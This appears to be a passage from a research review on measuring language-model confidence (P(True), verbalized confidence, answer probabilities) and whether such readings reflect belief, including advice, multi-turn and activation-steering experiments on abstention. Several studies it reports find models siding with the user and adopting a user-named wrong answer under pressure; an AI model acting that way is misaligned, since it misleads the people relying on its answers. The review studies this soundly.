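The BayesBench task closest to a true/false probe uses 100 Reddit posts about social conflicts. The model receives each post in parts and, after each part, answers a separate two-option question about whether the poster was at fault. The question does not become part of the conversation, so it cannot influence later readings. Samanta and colleagues again use both letter orders. When the model took part in the conversation, it was biased towards the user, most strongly early on, when the evidence was still ambiguous. Larger models reduced this bias as more facts arrived. At the end, taking part increased the error when the poster was at fault and reduced it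 when the poster was not, so the two effects mostly cancelled out in the average error.

### Agreeing and opposing advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how advice changes a model's confidence in its first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and read the probabilities of the option letters, corrected with a temperature of 3.3. A second prompt then described advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether the model could see its first answer.

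When the model's first answer was hidden and it received no advice, its final confidence matched its initial confidence almost exactly on average. Showing the model that answer, again with no advice, raised its confidence to about 0.21 above the correct level. The prompt contained no new evidence, so the increase was a response to the model's own earlier text.

Opposing advice changed confidence more than agreeing advice did, but Bayes' rule requires some of that difference. Advice with an accuracy of r should change the log-odds by ln(r / (1 − r)), upwards if it agrees and downwards if it disagrees. At r = 0.8 the change is 1.39 in either direction. Starting from 80%, agreement should raise confidence by 14 points to 94%, while disagreement should lower it by 30 points to 50%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared each observed change with the required one. With the first answer hidden,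 the average ratio of observed to required change was 1.095 for agreeing advice and 2.58 for opposing advice, so the model adjusted by about the right amount after agreement but overreacted to disagreement.

The ratios depend on the temperature, which came from the first question and may not suit a prompt with advice in it. A further result makes it hard to blame the temperature for the whole effect. Kumaran and colleagues found the initial confidence below which opposing advice changed the answer more than half the time. For a Bayesian reasoner, that threshold equals the adviser's accuracy:

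| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Observed threshold | Bayesian threshold | Implied fall in log-odds | Bayesian fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 92% | 60% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 96% | 70% | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The implied fall in confidence equals the log-odds of the observed threshold, because at that threshold the model is about equally likely to keep or change its answer. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet when it disagreed, the model changed most answers it had held with less than 77% confidence. A different positive temperature would change the 77% figure, but the model would still have changed its answers in response to uninformative advice.

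Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice, although it answered the original questions about as well.

### Four measures in one conversation

The advice in that experiment combined a disagreement with a specific alternative answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. A model answered a short factual question, and then the user asked again, agreed, or challenged the answer, with or without naming an alternative. Models often adopted an answer that the user named, whether it was right or wrong. Asking again or agreeing almost never corrected an error, and a challenge that named no alternative made answers unstable without improving them.

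On 200 TriviaQA questions with four follow-ups each, Tran measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence before and after the user's message in four ways. One was P(True), with the letters A and B as labels. This makes the study one of the few to follow true/false readings through a conversation. The measures behaved very differently:

| Measure | What it did after the user's message |
|---|---|
| P(True) | barely moved, except when the user argued for a wrong answer |
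| Verbalized confidence | fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising |
| Probability of the answer's own words | often rose on the same turns |
| Activation classifier, fitted to first answers only | rose when a wrong answer stayed wrong and when the model switched to the right one |

When the user argued for a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 in the cases where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. P(True) seems to have been measured for the model's current answer each time. If so, the 0.85 fall compares two different claims and doesn't meet the definition of an increment. It would also suggest that the model gave a low P(True) to the answer it had just adopted. When the user only asked again or agreed, the model usually kept its answer, so the small changes in those cases are closer to increments.

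The classifier's reading can rise when an answer is wrong, so a rise is not reliable evidence of truth. Of the first answers, 81 were wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked again. They covered 80 distinct questions, and the reading rose on 79 of them. Tran found the same pattern on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and some support for it in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold for four other models.

A retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer corrected 67 to 76% of such persistent errors, while a sentence on the same question without the answer corrected at most 12% by the main scoring method. An article on the right subject that omits the answer would therefore be a useful control for P(IK). If the score rose as much as it did with the rodeo article, the increase would reflect the topic rather than whether the model could now answer the question.

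### Did anyone test whether the changes were stable?

None of these studies set out to test the stability of an increment, but several varied something related:

| Study | Signal | Relevant variation |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | option letters, activations | definition of a jump in confidence |
| Welch and colleagues | answer's own words, yes/no labels | random words masked |
| Yoon and colleagues | correct answer's own words | different models |
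| Gai and colleagues | agreement among samples | cutoff, flaw-checking model |
| Kadavath and colleagues | trained P(IK) score | good and bad hints |
| Samanta and colleagues | option letters | letter order, division into messages, user's style |
| Kumaran and colleagues | option letters | advice with no information, different models |
| Tran | true/false labels and three others | wording of the user's challenge |

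BayesBench comes closest to testing whether changes in confidence reverse sign with letter order, since it takes every reading in both orders. But Samanta and colleagues averaged the orders before analysing the changes, which would hide a reversal. Calculating the changes separately for each order would reveal one without any new model runs. They also varied message length while holding the evidence fixed, and Qwen 3B's readings still changed considerably. On the Reddit posts, by contrast, the final error was about the same whether the poster sounded neutral, apologetic or defensive.

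There is also no direct test of whether a change in confidence predicts correctness better than a single reading does. Traces on the same question all start from the same confidence level, so ranking them by total gain gives the same order as ranking them by final level. Yoon and colleagues' total gains therefore add nothing to the final reading within a question, although the pattern of individual steps might.

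The available evidence does not favour using changes in confidence to compare answers across questions. In Tran's conversations, P(True) ranked right answers well both before and after the user's message, even though it hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed. Srey and colleagues' contrast between two prompts ranked claims no better than a single P(True) reading. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was more likely to change its answer when its initial confidence was lower, so large changes in confidence may partly reflect low starting levels.

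A suitable experiment would measure P(True) for several hundred labelled claims before and after the model reads a relevant text, using both label orders and a few wordings. It would then compare how well the first value, the second value and the change between them predict truth on held-out claims. The texts would have to support false claims as often as true ones. Otherwise the change would predict truth because the experimenter had supplied evidence for the true claims.

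## Does the reading show what the model believes?

P(True) may reflect what a model believes, but the evidence does not yet show that it does. Philosophers disagree about whether any ratio of token probabilities can measure a degree of belief. The most relevant experiments tested verbalized confidence and the probability of the chosen answer instead of P(True). On average, the two were about equally good at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer, but verbalized confidence was much worse at identifying correct answers.

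### Belief as readiness to say "yes"

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's credence in a claim by how readily the model agrees when asked about it. Suppose we ask a model "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.20, all ways of disagreeing 0.10, and replies that do neither 0.20.

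The probability of "Yes" alone is too low a measure because it leaves out "Indeed" and "Sure". The total for agreement, 0.70, is still too low, because some of the missing probability belongs to replies that avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore use

credence = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

which gives 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.88. As a practical approximation they count only "Yes" and "No", which is the same calculation as P(True) with different labels. They would rather not force the model to choose between the two, since an added instruction changes the text that the model is continuing.

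The definition applies to any claim and needs only the model's own probabilities. It also fits the natural idea that a "yes" becomes more likely as confidence grows. Hofweber and colleagues add that a stronger belief should be harder to give up when new evidence conflicts with it. This can be tested, and in the advice experiment with Gemma 3 12B, answers with lower initial confidence were easier to overturn.

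Hofweber and colleagues' main reservation is that some models may have no beliefs to measure. A false belief is defective, but a base model's internal state works as it should if it helps to predict text, whether or not the text is true. They conclude that base models generally lack beliefs, while models whose training rewards truthfulness might have them, though they concede that human raters can reward only what seems true to the raters. If they are right, good calibration is not a sign of belief. Kadavath and colleagues got well-calibrated true/false readings from a base model, and training on human feedback, which might create beliefs, tends to make the readings too extreme.

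The definition also covers only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal, so it fails for a model that can lie. It does not require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to one. If they don't, Hofweber and colleagues would keep the definition and consider the model less rational.

The strongest objection is that the ratio depends on the exact wording of the prompt, while a belief is about a fact. Xia and colleagues' oxidation example showed that rewording an instruction can move P(True) for the same answer from one extreme to the other. Defining belief as this ratio therefore means either treating these readings as different credences in the same claim or picking one prompt arbitrarily. Calling the model irrational does not answer the objection, because if every erratic reading counts as an irrational belief, no result could show that the probe had failed to measure belief.

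### The sceptical case

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, accept that models may have credences but doubt that current methods measure them. They understand a credence as a mental state that, together with an agent's goals, helps cause its behaviour. Some evidence suggests that models have states of roughly this kind, since classifiers can predict from activations whether a statement is true. But if a model's desires correlated with the truth, a classifier that detected desires would also succeed.

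Keeling and Street consider the same ratio of agreement to agreement plus disagreement, and reject it. They argue that it is arbitrary to leave out "probably" and "unlikely", since these words also express an attitude to the claim. But there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. They also raise the problem of wording.

Temperature also complicates the interpretation, because changing the sampling temperature changes the probabilities but presumably not the model's beliefs. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, which is usually 1. If they are right, temperature scaling moves P(True) away from the model's credence even as it brings P(True) closer to the actual share of true claims. Kumaran and colleagues found that scaled answer probabilities explained more of GPT-4o's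 later decisions not to answer than unscaled ones did (an R² of 0.153 against 0.063), which seems to point the other way. However, scaling also spreads out probabilities that were crowded near 1, and this alone can improve a statistical fit.

The best reply to the sceptics is that a reading can be good evidence of a belief without being equal to it. Forcing a true/false answer largely removes the problem of "probably", provided the two labels hold nearly all the probability. One can also average the readings over several wordings and report the spread. Keeling and Street discuss a version of this and answer that one would still need an independent reason to think the average reflects a credence. Given their account of credence, the most convincing reason would be that the reading predicts and helps explain what the model does.

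### Two signals that barely agree

If a model had a single degree of confidence that every method measured, the methods should roughly agree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 open-weight models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. On eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 10 in the same reply. Across questions, the correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen option averaged only 0.135.

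Placing criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks before the question raised the ratings and weakened their relation to the option probabilities. Telling the models to base their ratings on those probabilities made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues describe verbalized confidence as a lossy channel. If a model writes 9 or 10 almost every time, its ratings cannot show differences inside the model. The researchers do not treat the option probabilities as the true confidence either, so we cannot tell from the low correlation which signal, if either, is closer to belief.

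### Will the model stand by its answer?

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) compared both signals with what models did next. In the first stage, a model answered a multiple-choice question. It then saw the question and its answer in a separate prompt and rated how likely the answer was to be right, using either one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, the model saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user (A) and abstaining (B). The first stage did not mention this decision.

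The other signal was the probability the model gave its chosen option in the first stage, corrected with a temperature that Kumaran fitted on separate questions. The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8. Four models answered questions without written reasoning, using a four-option version of SimpleQA and the ten-option MMLU-Pro.

The corrected answer probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. For verbalized confidence the range was 0.51 to 0.68, leaving out one case in which the model answered 100 almost every time. The table shows how well each signal predicted right answers and the later decision, using the ten phrases for verbalized confidence. (These AUROCs are cross-validated and differ slightly from the ranges above.)

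| Questions | Model | Verbalized: right answer | Verbalized: decision | Answer probability: right answer | Answer probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
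| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Kumaran's main measure is the AUROC for the decision minus the AUROC for the right answer. This difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 for the phrases (median 0.13), from −0.05 to 0.25 for the numbers (median 0.20), and from −0.06 to 0.14 for the answer probabilities (median 0.02). A more neutral decision prompt, without a warning to be careful, cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35% but did not change the overall pattern.

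Averaged over the eight rows, verbalized confidence predicted the decision about as well as the answer probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73, so the gap does not show that verbalized confidence is the better guide to behaviour. The two signals differ mainly on right answers, where the averages are 0.59 for verbalized confidence and 0.71 for the answer probabilities.

A gap can also arise when confidence is an imperfect estimate of whether an answer is right. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 90% and another 100 at 60%, and abstains whenever its rating is below 75%. The ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. If 70 of the first group and 50 of the second are right, the AUROC for right answers is 0.60, so the gap is 0.40.

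Kumaran therefore removed from each phrase rating the part that a straight-line fit to the answer probability could predict. What remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but identified right answers no better than chance (0.49). In the reverse test, the part of the answer probability that the phrase rating could not predict still predicted both right answers (0.69) and decisions (0.63). Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the answer.

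The result supports the slightly weaker conclusion that something unrelated to correctness affects both the rating and the decision. It could be a readiness to commit or an error of judgment. If a model overestimates answers that look familiar, it will rate them highly and then stand by them. People also act on false beliefs, so verbalized confidence could reflect belief even if its accuracy is poor. The prompts may also matter, because the rating and decision prompts both show the finished answer, while the model produces the answer probability before any answer is shown.

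In models that reason before answering, the contrast is less clear. Verbalized confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted right answers in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median gap of 0.16. But Kumaran could also read answer probabilities in seven combinations, and in four of those, verbalized confidence identified right answers better than the answer probabilities did. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the answer probability. Answer probabilities are often saturated after a long chain of reasoning, so Kumaran took most of the probability readings shortly before the reasoning ended.

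### Changing the decision from inside

A signal can predict a decision without having any influence on it. To test for influence, researchers steer the model's activations.

Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, which could abstain by choosing a fifth option. They took the difference between the model's activations on questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and its activations on questions where the margin was small. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting this difference. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme, and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. As the model abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

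Their statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how much confidence the model required. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because the model always chose its most probable option, so shifting enough probability away from abstaining is the same as deciding to answer. They also built the steering pattern partly from the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows that the pattern controls abstention, but it does not isolate confidence in the answer.

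Kumaran's later experiment largely avoids this problem because the patterns came from activations recorded before the model had the option to abstain. Classifiers trained on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was right. Classifiers trained on activations from the end of the question, before the answer options, scored only 0.68 and 0.53.

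Kumaran then contrasted the model's activations for answers with high and low verbalized confidence, removed the part of the resulting pattern that overlapped with a similar pattern for answer probability, and added the rest to the activations while the model was deciding whether to answer. Steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate, while steering towards high confidence lowered it only a little, perhaps because the model abstained on just 15% of questions without steering. Adding the part specific to answer probability also changed the abstention rate. Both signals therefore seem to reflect internal states that can influence the decision, at least in this model. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two patterns were too similar to separate cleanly.

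### Which signal would P(True) resemble?

These experiments measured the probabilities of answer options, not P(True), so their results may not apply to P(True). Like verbalized confidence, P(True) is a judgment about an answer shown in the prompt, but it comes from the logits and can take any value between 0 and 1, as an answer probability does.

How P(True) behaves on right answers depends on why verbalized confidence does poorly on them. If the main reason is that a written rating is too coarse, P(True) should behave more like the answer probability. If judging a finished answer draws on different information from choosing one, P(True) should have the same weakness as verbalized confidence. In Tran's conversations, P(True), verbalized confidence and the answer probability changed in different ways, which suggests that P(True) may not match either of the other two.

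Adding P(True) to Kumaran's two-stage design would test this directly. The experimenter would measure P(True) after the model answers and before any mention of abstaining, then compute its AUROC for predicting correct answers and for predicting decisions to answer or abstain. If P(True) resembles the answer probability, the two AUROCs should be nearly equal, and P(True) should still predict correctness after the part it shares with verbalized confidence is removed. If it resembles verbalized confidence, the AUROC should be higher for decisions, and removing the part it shares with the answer probability should leave something that predicts decisions but not correctness.

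It would help to record the probabilities of all ten confidence phrases, not just the phrase the model writes. Averaging the phrases' confidence levels, weighted by these probabilities, would give a graded version of verbalized confidence. If this average identified right answers much better than the written phrase, the coarseness of the ten-phrase scale would be the likely explanation.

In Kumaran's second stage, A means standing by the answer. If A also means "True" in the probe, a model that leans towards A will tend both to call its answers true and to stand by them. P(True) will then appear to predict behaviour when both only reflect that lean. Swapping the letters independently in the two prompts prevents this. The experiment also needs enough abstentions for a precise estimate. Gemma 4 abstained on only 32 of its 500 MMLU-Pro questions, and the 95% interval for its gap with the ten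 phrases ran from 0.07 to 0.29.

If P(True) did predict decisions, a steering test could follow, using a pattern built from high and low P(True) with the parts shared with the other two signals removed. The steering should change abstention under both letter orders, because otherwise it may only be pushing the model towards a letter.

### Predicting behaviour, tracking truth and causing behaviour

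What a reading has to do depends on its use:

| Use | What the reading must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which answers to rely on | Track truth | Compare readings with labelled answers |
| Forecasting when a model will decline to answer | Predict behaviour | Compare readings with later decisions |
| Making a model more or less willing to answer | Reflect a state that causes behaviour | Change the state and measure the decisions |

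A user can filter out wrong answers with P(True) without knowing whether it is connected to the model's decisions. A forecast of the model's behaviour can be highly accurate even if the model is usually wrong. Steering the model also requires a causal link, because a reading can predict behaviour merely by sharing a cause with it. The probe is a separate run of the model, so the P(True) reading itself never causes a later decision, and only the internal state behind it could.

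Behaviour alone does not reveal how strongly a model believes something either, because it also depends on how much certainty the model requires before it acts. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a corrected confidence of about 77%, and Gemma 3 27B at about 39%. If both models had a corrected confidence of 60%, GPT-4o would usually abstain and Gemma would usually answer.

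Calling a reading a belief requires a wider range of tests than any single use in the table. The state behind the reading should respond to evidence and affect many kinds of action, though the reading need not be accurate, since beliefs can be false. Suppose a model gives a high P(True) to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If asked to plan a visit to the Australian parliament, the model should book a flight to Canberra. If steering lowers that P(True), the model should become more likely to check the city before booking.
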